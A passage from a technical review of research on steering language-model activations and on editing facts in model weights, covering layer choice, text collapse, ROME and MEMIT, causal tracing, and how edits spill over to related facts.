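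Steering mainly damaged answers that the model already had right. With three layers, there were 518 test cases for the answer-scored sets in which the right answer was "no" and the unsteered model chose it. In 419 of these, the unsteered model gave "no" a probability of at least 99%. Steering lowered that probability in 95.5% of the 419, by about 15 points on average, and reversed the answer in 12.4% of them. The two answers together usually kept most of their probability, so the model still gave a clear answer even when steering made it wrong.

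The method for building the vectors should prevent a lean towards "yes". Nguyen and colleagues describe the difference between each pair of examples as a behaviour term plus or minus a term for the answer word. If "yes" is the right answer in half the pairs and "no" in the other half, the answer-word terms cancel in the average. Nelwan and Wicaksono still found a lean, which suggests that the cancellation is incomplete or that later layers turn a push towards the trait into a push towards "yes".

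Oracle selection avoids the problem by choosing layers that push towards the right answer on each question, so its advantage comes partly from knowing which way to push. To test how much the particular layers matter, Nelwan and Wicaksono steered each question with the best three layers for a different question that had the same right answer. In Llama-3, this kept about 89% of the gain, averaged over the six traits. On the impact questions, a question's own layers gave 33.0 points, compared with 30.0 for layers from another question with the same answer and 13.0 for layers from one with the opposite answer. Most of the gain therefore comes from matching the layers to "yes" or "no", although individual questions do benefit from their own layers.

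When a question has only two possible answers, choosing among thousands of sets of layers can amount to choosing the answer, so the oracle results are hard to apply to factual steering, where there are many possible answers. The yes/no format also rules out near misses, since the only wrong answer is the opposite of the right one.

### Collapse as the dose grows

To check whether the text stayed coherent, Nelwan and Wicaksono asked the steered model to explain each answer in up to 200 tokens and measured the perplexity with GPT-2-medium. They counted a severe collapse whenever steering raised perplexity by more than 100. Of the 942 severe collapses, 915 (97%) came from the allies questions in Llama-3 with a coefficient of 1. This combination had 30 collapses with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. It had only 100 test questions, so these counts include many sets of layers tried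 on the same question. The other 23 combinations of trait, model and coefficient produced 27 collapses in total.

None of the 942 cases occurred with a coefficient of 1/√K. On the allies questions, steering Llama-3 at the answer-scored layers with a coefficient of 1 raised average perplexity by 160 with three layers and 810 with four. With a coefficient of 1/√K, it rose by only 7 in both cases. Steering four layers was therefore safe at a lower strength, even for the trait and model most prone to collapse.

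Nelwan and Wicaksono summarise their findings as "direction over magnitude", and argue that text collapses because the steering direction crowds out everything else in the normalised residual stream. This fits their finding that the length of the stream at the last layer stayed about the same during collapses. Direction explains the wrong answers well, but the collapses depended on how strongly the model was steered, because it takes a larger push for one direction to crowd out the others. In their appendix, they accordingly attribute collapse to accumulated magnitude.

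Aya was much more resistant than Llama-3. Its text stayed fluent when steering was applied to sets of layers that made Llama-3's text collapse, apparently because each push had a much weaker effect on Aya's output. Nelwan and Wicaksono consider this comparison provisional.

### When to stop adding layers

The practical version of their method has to choose which layers to steer, and how many, without access to the right answer. It first converts the question into 25 numbers that summarise its meaning. A small neural network uses these numbers to rank the 32 layers, and a separate classifier uses them to predict whether the right answer is yes or no.

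The system then steers the top-ranked layer, then the top two, and so on. At each step, it measures the probability of the predicted answer and the total probability of "yes" and "no" among all possible tokens. It stops when

- another layer raises the predicted answer by less than 0.1 percentage points
- "yes" and "no" together fall below 30%
- their total drops by more than 30 points in one step.

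It then uses the number of layers that made the model favour the predicted answer most, excluding any step that triggered one of the last two rules. It tries up to five layers if the unsteered model already favours the predicted answer, and up to three otherwise.

On average, the system steered 2.6 layers in Llama-3 and 1.8 in Aya. The first rule ended the search for 86% of the questions, and the other two for less than 2%. Compared with always steering three predicted layers, stopping early raised the average gain from 8.6 to 8.8 points and reduced the rise in perplexity from 3.2 to 2.0. For Llama-3 on the questions about allies, it reduced the rise in perplexity from 45.4 to 20.1, but also reduced the gain in right answers from 15.9 points to 10.6. Early stopping lowers the risk of collapse mainly by limiting how many layers the system steers, since it never checks the fluency of a longer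 answer.

With three layers, the predictor achieved 93% of the gain from exhaustive search in Llama-3 and 65% in Aya, on questions with room to improve. But persona questions make prediction unusually easy. The statement itself shows whether it expresses the trait, so the classifier identified the right answer in 96.6% of test cases. A question about who awarded an honorary doctorate rarely contains such a clue.

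### The same traits in five models

Nguyen and colleagues tested TopoSteer on the same six traits, using two Llama-3 models and three Qwen2.5 models. Their LayerNavigator results closely match Nelwan and Wicaksono's for the Llama model that both studies tested. The table shows the average probability of the right answer with the layers LayerNavigator selects.

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Two | Three |
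|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 66.7 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 |

Adding a third layer helped two models and hurt three. Even within one model, the effect of adding layers depended on the rule used to select them. On Qwen2.5-3B, steering the layers selected by LayerNavigator made little difference, regardless of how many were used. The TopoSteer variant, which selected mostly late layers, raised the average to 71.8% with one layer, 77.6% with two and 79.7% with three.

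Nguyen and colleagues also tested the per-question predictor, with a different text encoder and without the stopping rule. On Llama-3-8B, their version raised the right answer by about 8 points, averaged over one, two and three layers, while Nelwan and Wicaksono's version raised it by about 13 points on the same traits. The benefit therefore seems to depend on details of how the predictor is built. The predictor beat the TopoSteer variant's fixed sets in four of the five models, but on Qwen2.5-3B it scored 68.6%, against 76.4% for the fixed sets.

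Steering more layers can also harm a model's knowledge without making its text less fluent, which is a form of spillover. Nguyen and colleagues gave the models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while steering them towards conscientiousness. With one layer, Llama-3-3B scored slightly above its unsteered 59.6%. With two layers it lost 0.7 points, and with three it lost between 2.7 and 3.1, depending on the selection rule. The perplexity of its writing on the conscientiousness questions hardly changed. With three layers, Llama-3-8B lost between 1.3 and 1.8 points, while the Qwen models lost less than one point.

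## Editing facts in the weights at one layer or several

Most of the steering experiments so far shifted traits, styles or yes/no answers. Knowledge editing has targeted particular facts from the start, for example making a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Much of the later work follows two methods from 2022, ROME and MEMIT. ROME changes the weights of one layer, while MEMIT changes those of several.

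### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME together with causal tracing, a test of which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter records every activation.
2. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", and the model mostly loses the answer.
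3. The experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores one activation, at one layer and one token, to its value from the first run. The rest of the network then computes as usual.

The effect of that activation is

P(answer, noisy run with one activation restored) − P(answer, noisy run)

If noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0% and restoring one activation raises it to 30%, the effect of restoring that activation is 30 percentage points.

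Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points on average. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name. They also conjectured that any one of those middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

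### ROME: one layer as a memory

A feed-forward network ends by multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights, W. ROME treats this matrix as a memory. The input vector is a key, k, which identifies the subject, and the output vector is a value, Wk, which holds the information the layer stores about that subject.

To edit a fact, ROME first computes the subject's key, k\*, by averaging over short texts that end with its name. It then searches for a new value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer when v\* replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else. Finally, ROME changes the weights:

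W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises which keys commonly occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse turns the change away from them. The effect of the edit is easier to see from the layer's output. For any key k, the output changes by

s(k) · (v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

For the subject's own key, s is 1, so the layer returns exactly v\*. A key with an s of 0.1 gets a tenth of the same change to its output.

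Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of the edits tested, and in 96.4% of cases with reworded prompts. When they tried each layer separately, edits carried over to reworded prompts best around layer 18, close to the layers tracing had identified.

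### MEMIT: dividing the change

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to thousands of facts with MEMIT, which edits several consecutive layers. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8.

MEMIT first finds z, the activation that would make the model give the new answer if it appeared at the last of these layers, L. The required change is z − h, where h is the current activation there. Starting with the earliest layer, it asks each layer l to supply

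r = (z − h) / (L − l + 1)

and recomputes h after each edit. Layer 3 therefore supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If each edit delivers what it should, all six layers contribute equally. The changes are also smaller overall. Six pushes of one-sixth the length have a combined squared length of 6 × 1/36, a sixth of that of one full push.

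MEMIT sets the total change in advance and subtracts what earlier layers have already supplied, so it avoids the accumulating change that complicates steering at every layer.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error across new and old memories. This lets MEMIT insert many facts in one calculation.

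After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer outranked the true one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT, which edits several layers, and 50.2% with ROME, which edits one. ROME worked well for up to ten edits and began to deteriorate at 32. The gap may not be due only to the number of layers, because ROME inserted the facts one after another and MEMIT inserted them together. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) removed that difference by having MEMIT edit one fact at a time too. MEMIT then lost just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but its new edits succeeded less often.

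In a more direct test, Meng and colleagues varied which layers MEMIT edits. They found that editing more of the layers identified by causal tracing improved success, generalization to rewordings, and specificity. Editing late layers worked considerably worse.

### Newer editors and fewer layers

Both methods are now used mainly as baselines, though newer editors still build on them. MEMIT calculates the change needed at the last layer and assigns a share of it to earlier layers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* that this is a mistake, because an earlier layer may need a change in a different direction to produce the same answer.

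They tested this without changing any weights. For 200 CounterFact facts, they replaced one layer's feed-forward output and measured how much the new answer's probability rose. With a change calculated for that layer alone, the probability rose by close to 100 percentage points at every layer MEMIT would edit. With the share of the change that MEMIT assigns to each layer, the rise was close to 100 points only at the last layer and below 10 at the first. Part of that difference is expected, since a fifth or a sixth of a change should have less effect than the whole change. However, the two changes also pointed in increasingly different directions at earlier layers, which a difference in size alone can't explain.

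Li and colleagues then calculated a new change for each layer in turn, with the earlier edits in place. In Llama-3-8B, the search took 25 steps at the first layer, 11 at the second, fewer than one on average at the third and none after that. Because two layers were enough, their method, BLUE, edits only the first and last of MEMIT's layers. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. AlphaEdit is a more recent editor that restricts its changes to protect existing knowledge. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

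| Editor | New answer preferred | Preferred when reworded | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 94.1 | 83.8 |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.9 | 97.3 | 75.2 |

MEMIT improved a lot and AlphaEdit a little. The gains were smaller in GPT-J, where MEMIT's success rate rose only from 98.6% to 99.7%, though its specificity rose by 11 points. BLUE changes both the number of layers and how it calculates each push, so we can't tell from the table which change matters more. The step counts suggest that the calculation matters more, because once the first two layers have a suitable push, the others add almost nothing.

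For single edits, one layer can be enough. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a refined version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer in turn. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the best fixed layer for the whole dataset. On one set of questions in GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 0.999 and the best layer for each fact scored 1.000. The largest gaps they report were on biographical text, where the fixed layer scored 0.826 and the best layer for each fact 0.890 in GPT-2 XL, and 0.854 and 0.930 in Gemma-3-12B.

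Choosing a layer for each input made much more difference when Gadgil and colleagues steered with difference-in-means vectors than it did with ROME, probably because ROME calculates a new value for every fact and so can adapt its edit to the input even when the layer is fixed. A difference-in-means vector is the same for every question, so steering with it can adapt only through the choice of layer.

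### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

ROME and MEMIT assume that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact and edited it at each of nine layers. Tracing located many of the facts outside the early-to-middle layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example at layers 1–3 or 16–20.

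They measured an edit's success as a share of the possible improvement:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. Raising it from 20% to 80% scores 0.75. They scaled the tracing effect in a similar way, so that 1 means restoring the activations brought the true answer all the way back. To get a stronger signal, they restored five adjacent layers at a time and used the token with the largest effect.

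If the assumption were right, ROME should work best on facts that tracing locates at the edited layer. But the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

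ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% of variation explained by the layer probably reflects the gap between the last layer and the others. Because so many edits were near-perfect, there was also little variation left for tracing to explain. On reworded prompts, a harder test, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing still added just 2.4 points.

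Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues tried four others. One restored the answer the model gave under noise, one erased the true answer, and one made the true answer more probable. The fourth, fact forcing, closely imitates tracing because it trained the model to give the true answer while noise was applied to the subject. They made each kind of edit with ordinary fine-tuning at one layer and at five, with ROME at one layer, and with MEMIT at five. The table shows how many percentage points of variation tracing explained beyond the choice of layer.

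| Edit | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME, one layer | MEMIT, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Restore the noisy answer | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Erase the true answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strengthen the true answer | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Force the true answer under noise | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The maximum was 3.2 points, for the edit that most resembled tracing. The choice of layer alone explained 58.5% on average.

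Editing five layers made little difference to the agreement between tracing and editing, even though the five edited layers could exactly match the five restored ones. Looking only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers didn't improve the agreement either, and tracing added 0.2 points for ROME on those facts. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a different way of locating facts that sets activations to zero.

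### Changing a fact where the model does not store it

One simple explanation is that information about a subject builds up in the residual stream as successive layers add to it, so a large enough addition at one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a more detailed mechanism, beginning with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes

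output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is x, which comes only from the third number. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The study calls the second number dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 3 and an experimenter wants the network to behave as if it were 5. The obvious way is to change the third number, which normally carries the information. Another way is to take the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, and set the activation's position along it to what it would be for an input of 5. The three numbers become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as intended, although the third number is still 3.

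The study found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Changing a feed-forward layer's activation along one well-chosen direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Replacing that layer's whole activation with the one from a prompt about a Roman landmark had almost no effect, so the layer wasn't normally supplying the city. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits were approximately equivalent to changing the activation along one direction. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect by itself, success fell below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

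An edit can therefore succeed by opening a path that the model doesn't normally use. According to the study, such paths are likely to exist in most feed-forward layers between the part of a network that writes a piece of information and the part that reads it. That would explain why ROME works at so many layers, and why its success at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

### The case for localisation

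Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. They argue that tracing shows where a model carries a fact, which is a different question from where an edit can best change it.

Meng and colleagues' original claims were also mostly about averages. They conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, which implies that the exact layer shouldn't matter much within that range. Tracing could then identify a good range of layers to edit, even if it couldn't help choose the layer for each fact. The poor results from MEMIT's late-layer edits fit this defence.

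Later tests give mixed support for using tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared average tracing effects with average edit success in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, the correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working at layers with weak tracing effects. Datta and colleagues found that layers chosen by tracing scored 0.69 and 0.68 on the biographical text, while the best fixed layers scored 0.83 and 0.85. Their alternative method uses gradients to estimate how small changes at each layer would affect the old and new answers. It chose better layers than tracing without making any trial edits.

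Some of the disagreement may come from noise in tracing. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Results that vary this much are unlikely to predict the best layer for editing a single fact, even if that fact is stored in a fixed place.

Researchers still use tracing. *Moir* (2026), a new editing method, uses it to choose six adjacent layers in each model, and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing on Gemma-2-2B, but chose layers 3–10 only after also comparing edits to eight bands of layers on the same 1,000 facts, which is a safer way to choose than tracing.

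### What carries over to steering

A ROME edit acts much like a steering vector because it adds a fixed direction, v\* − Wk\*, to the residual stream, with a strength s(k) that depends on the input. Wang and Veitch (2025) make the same point about any weight change of this form in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, and use it to test localisation in steering. Earlier researchers had made a seven-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention modules. They chose the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and found that steering every head worked no better.

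Wang and Veitch also found that those 16 heads worked much better than random ones with difference-in-means vectors. But when they trained the interventions, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen 16, and both sets came close to matching an intervention trained on all the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were enough on their own. So a location can look special, or useless, because of how the experimenter made the vector.

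Editing research partly supplies the single-layer test that Chang and Yasin left out. Li and colleagues steered a model by replacing one layer's output during a run, leaving the weights unchanged. Changing the output at one layer and one token produced the chosen answer almost every time. They had optimised each change for that exact answer and prompt, so the result is an upper bound on what steering one layer can do. Even so, a need to control many layers separately is unlikely to explain why steering every layer produced "MIT" instead of "Harvard". The average of an explanation's activations may be a poor vector for steering towards "Harvard".

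The strength of these changes is harder to carry over to steering. In GPT-J, MEMIT allows a change of up to three-quarters of the activation's length, but only at the last token of the subject's name. A steering vector that large, added at every token, could easily garble the text.

An edit is also permanent and affects every later prompt, so ROME and MEMIT have to protect other facts, and much of their mathematics is for that purpose. Chang and Yasin's experiment doesn't need this protection because it uses a steering vector for a single question. A vector left in place for every prompt would need it, but the usual methods for making steering vectors don't provide it.

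CounterFact's standard score can't detect related but wrong answers, because it compares only the new answer with the old one. If an edit was meant to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris and the model answered "Lyon", the edit would still count as a success if the model rated Paris more probable than Seattle.

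## Edits that spread to related facts

CounterFact's specificity score measures spillover with neighbourhood questions, which repeat the edited question for other subjects that had the same original answer. If an edit changes the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to New York, a neighbourhood question might be "Where is the Louvre?", and the model should still give "Paris" a higher probability than "New York".

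Single edits look fairly safe by this test when the prompt doesn't mention the edited subject. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used ROME to insert 1,683 false facts into GPT-J, one at a time. The share of neighbourhood questions the model passed fell only from 82.4% to 80.3%. The damage was much greater when the edited subject appeared in the prompt.

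### Questions that mention the edited subject

Wang and colleagues used two harder tests. Relation questions are about another property of the edited subject. Distracted neighbourhood questions state the edited fact and then ask about a neighbour. The table shows the percentage of questions on which GPT-J ranked the true answer above the inserted one.

| Test | Example | Unedited | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
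| Neighbourhood | The Louvre Museum is located in | 82.4 | 80.3 |
| Relation | The color of Eiffel Tower is | 79.7 | 11.9 |
| Distracted neighbourhood | Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in | 62.0 | 30.4 |

On relation questions, the edited model gave the inserted answer an average probability of 48.4%, against 3.3% for the true one. It tended to give New York as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. On distracted neighbourhood questions, the averages were 24.9% and 10.5%. The false sentence in the prompt is part of the problem there. It lowers even the unedited model's score from 82.4% to 62.0%, and the edit then halves that.

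Other kinds of editor failed too. WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory, and MEND trains a second network to make its edits. Both scored about 25% on relation questions and below 6% on distracted neighbourhood questions.

In these failures, the edited model repeats the inserted answer where it doesn't belong. In Chang and Yasin's example, by contrast, the steered Gemma answered MIT, which was neither the answer they steered towards nor the one it gave without steering. These tests would miss a third answer like that, as would CounterFact's standard score.

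### Attention drift

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to attention. Each attention head assigns weights that determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. After an edit, some heads at the last token of the prompt give far too much weight to the edited subject, a problem they call attention drift.

They first looked for where the damage enters by running the edited model on distracted neighbourhood questions and copying its activations into the unedited model, six layers at a time. The full edit had lowered the probability of the true answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying the feed-forward outputs near the edited layer reproduced up to 4.59 points of this drop, which is unsurprising because ROME had changed those weights. Copying the attention outputs in the middle and upper layers reproduced up to 3.74 points, although ROME had not changed the attention modules.

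The inserted answer was more probable when the attention weights had changed more, with a correlation of 0.49 on distracted neighbourhood questions and 0.62 on relation questions. Its probability correlated less with how far the edit had moved the activation, at 0.01 and 0.31 respectively.

Drift and wrong answers could be correlated only because strong edits cause each separately. To test this, Wang and colleagues reran the edited model with its attention weights in ten consecutive layers replaced by those of the unedited model. On distracted neighbourhood questions, the probability of the inserted answer fell by 54.0% and that of the true answer rose by 28.6%. On relation questions, the inserted answer's probability fell by 89.6% and the true answer's rose by 739.2%. (A rise of 739.2% would take the true answer's probability from 3.3% to about 28%, well above the unedited model's average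 of 8.8%, so this test probably used a different sample of questions.) Correcting only the weight that the last token gives to the subject's last token had nearly the same effect as replacing all the weights. This is strong evidence that the edit does most of its damage through attention to the subject.

The drift may come from how ROME searches for a new value. The search favours any vector that makes the model give the new answer, including one that draws attention regardless of the question. In 100 further edits, Wang and colleagues prevented the search from relying on changes to the attention weights. About half the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%, and for these the score on distracted neighbourhood questions was 40.3%, compared with 16.0% under ordinary ROME and 56.0% before editing. Among the other half, the success rate fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. Many edits therefore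 seem to work partly by drawing extra attention to the subject.

### A remedy and its cost

Blocking that route completely makes too many edits fail, so Wang and colleagues penalise only excessive attention. Their method, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a term to the search:

total loss = ROME's loss + γ Σ KL(attention before ‖ attention after)

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers only heads whose attention to the subject exceeds the highest value for any head in the same layer of the unedited model. Restricting only these heads worked better than restricting all heads, both for making the edit succeed and for protecting other facts.

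With SADR, ROME's score in GPT-J rose from 11.9% to 27.8% on relation questions, still far below the unedited model's 79.7%, and from 30.4% to 49.4% on distracted neighbourhood questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that edits may also erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject, which restricting attention would not restore.

The new answer was still more likely than the old one in 99.8% of cases on the original wording and 96.4% on rewordings, down from 99.9% and 99.6%. But its average probability on rewordings fell much further, from 76.9% to 53.7%, so some of the protection comes with a weaker edit. Each edit also took 9.65 seconds instead of 7.80.

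### Several edits to one subject

Correcting a model's knowledge of a person may take several edits, for example to the person's team and citizenship. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found that such edits interfere with each other. The CounterFact dataset has on average only 1.1 facts per subject, so they built one with 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects and at least three facts for each.

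ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did markedly worse on sets of edits to the same subject than on equally large sets of edits to different subjects. Three other editors showed little difference but were less effective overall. The tests covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, and each was repeated 30 times with different facts. In a further experiment, the first edit in a sequence was retained much less well if the last edit concerned the same subject, so later edits were damaging earlier ones.

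The cause is the subject's key, which the model computes at the last token of the name, before it reads "plays for" or "is a citizen of". The keys for two facts about one person are therefore almost identical, and Duan and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1. A layer can return only one vector for one key, so if the first edit makes it return v₁, the second makes it return v₂ instead. The search for v₂ starts from a model that already contains the first edit, so v₂ may preserve some of v₁, but the search does not require this.

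Edited models fail relation questions partly because the edited layer returns almost the same altered vector whenever the subject appears, whether the question is about its city or its colour. Later layers must then select the information needed to answer the question, and attention drift interferes with that selection.

The usual neighbourhood score did not reflect this interference. When Duan and colleagues raised the number of MEMIT edits per subject from one to three, success on the edited facts fell but the neighbourhood score stayed the same.

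### Changes that ought to spread

Some spread is desirable because changing one fact changes others that depend on it. If an edit changes the model's answer for the capital of France to Lyon, the model should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Otherwise, its answers would contradict each other.

To separate wanted changes from errors, researchers have to decide in advance which answers an edit should change. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label each test question as related or unrelated to the edit, so that they could exclude questions whose answers the edit might properly affect. For example, one edit changes the citizenship of the German chemist Carl Bosch to Canadian. A model might then reasonably infer that he was born in Canada, so a question about his gender is a fair test of spillover, but one about his birthplace isn't.

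This gives a cleaner measure of error, but it leaves out the cases that are hardest to judge. For example, citizenship makes a birthplace more likely but doesn't determine it. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) changed GPT-J's activation for the mathematician Leonhard Euler so that his field became opera, and the model wrote that he was born in Venice and studied in Rome. Opera composers need not be born in Italy, but the two often go together in text. Hernandez and colleagues count this result partly as a loss of Euler's identity and partly as consistency with correlations between facts.

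REMEDI changes one token's activation at one layer, and only when the edited entity appears, so it left answers about neighbouring entities unchanged and scored 100 on the neighbourhood test. Despite this perfect score, it changed much else about the entities it edited. The model's descriptions of each entity before and after the edit had a similarity score of 24.8, close to ROME's 27.0. Writing the new fact in the prompt instead gave 40.5.

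### Over-spreading in KnowledgeSmith

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of spread. They arranged facts in biology, economics, history and physics into hierarchies, from broad concepts to specific details, and generated multiple-choice questions about them. Some answers should change after an update, such as those that reverse the edited fact or follow from it in several steps, while others should stay the same. They applied AlphaEdit and an unlearning method, ReLearn, to 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, using one to 10,000 training examples.

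GPT-4o also classified the failures in responses to open-ended questions. The rate of over-spreading, meaning unintended changes to related facts, was 35% after editing and 15% after unlearning. In one example, changing the date of general relativity also changed the model's date for special relativity. The rate of contradictions between the new fact and related ones was 30% after editing and 12% after unlearning. The old fact remained in place more often after unlearning (35%) than after editing (20%).

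It is unclear whether these are percentages of all answers or only of the failures. If only of the failures, they don't show that editing over-spreads more often, because one method may have failed more than the other. The categories also overlap, since the six rates for editing add up to 130%.

Luo and colleagues' other measure of over-spreading is harder to interpret. For editing, they use

1 − accuracy on multi-step questions

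as a stand-in for unintended change. But multi-step questions are among those whose answers should change. A model that learned the new fact and drew none of its consequences would get them wrong and count as over-spreading, although its real problem would be too little spread. This may be why their account of where the problem is worst is inconsistent. They name the higher levels of the hierarchy in their summary of findings and the lower levels in their detailed results. The classified failures are better evidence that editing spreads too far, despite the doubt about what the percentages mean.

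### Does editing more layers cause more spillover?

If broad interventions disturb related facts, spillover should rise with the number of edited layers. Meng and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they compared different sets of layers for MEMIT, and their results suggest the opposite. But they used the ordinary neighbourhood test, which misses most of the damage that Wang and colleagues found.

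ROME edits one layer and MEMIT edits several, so Wang and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison of single-layer and multi-layer editing on the harder tests. Higher scores mean less spillover.

| Model | Layers MEMIT edits | Relation: ROME | Relation: MEMIT | Distracted: ROME | Distracted: MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 47.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | 6 | 11.9 | 25.8 | 30.4 | 38.0 |
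| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 29.4 | 17.4 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5 | 34.9 | 15.9 | 55.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 | 15.1 | 35.2 | 8.8 | 16.2 |

MEMIT, which edits several layers, caused less spillover than ROME, which edits one, on both tests in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but more on both in Llama-3 and Llama-2. The strength of the edits may explain part of this. MEMIT's edits also carried over to reworded prompts less well than ROME's in GPT-J (95.5% against 99.6%) and GPT-NeoX (90.5% against 98.8%), while both methods reached 99.5% in Llama-3. The methods also calculate their changes differently and sometimes edit layers that are far apart, as in GPT-NeoX, where ROME edited layer 5 and MEMIT edited layers 13 to 16.

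BLUE, which edits only two layers, provides some evidence for editing fewer layers. When Li and colleagues added it to four editors in three models, specificity on CounterFact rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons and fell by less than one point in the other two. However, the benefit may come from how BLUE calculates the changes. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from optimising the changes to five layers of Llama-3 together, without reducing the number of layers. Specificity reached 78.9%, compared with 67.9% for AlphaEdit at the same five layers and 75.2% for AlphaEdit with BLUE at two.

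Chen and colleagues also show why comparing edits by the number of layers could mislead. They ran AlphaEdit on one, two, three and five layers of Llama-3 and measured how much of the intended change was missing at the last edited layer. The shortfall shrank as they added layers, though about a third of the change was still missing with five. Separately, they multiplied the finished five-layer edit by different amounts, and larger multiples made it more successful but less specific. A five-layer edit may therefore spread more than a one-layer edit simply because it delivers a larger dose of the intended change.

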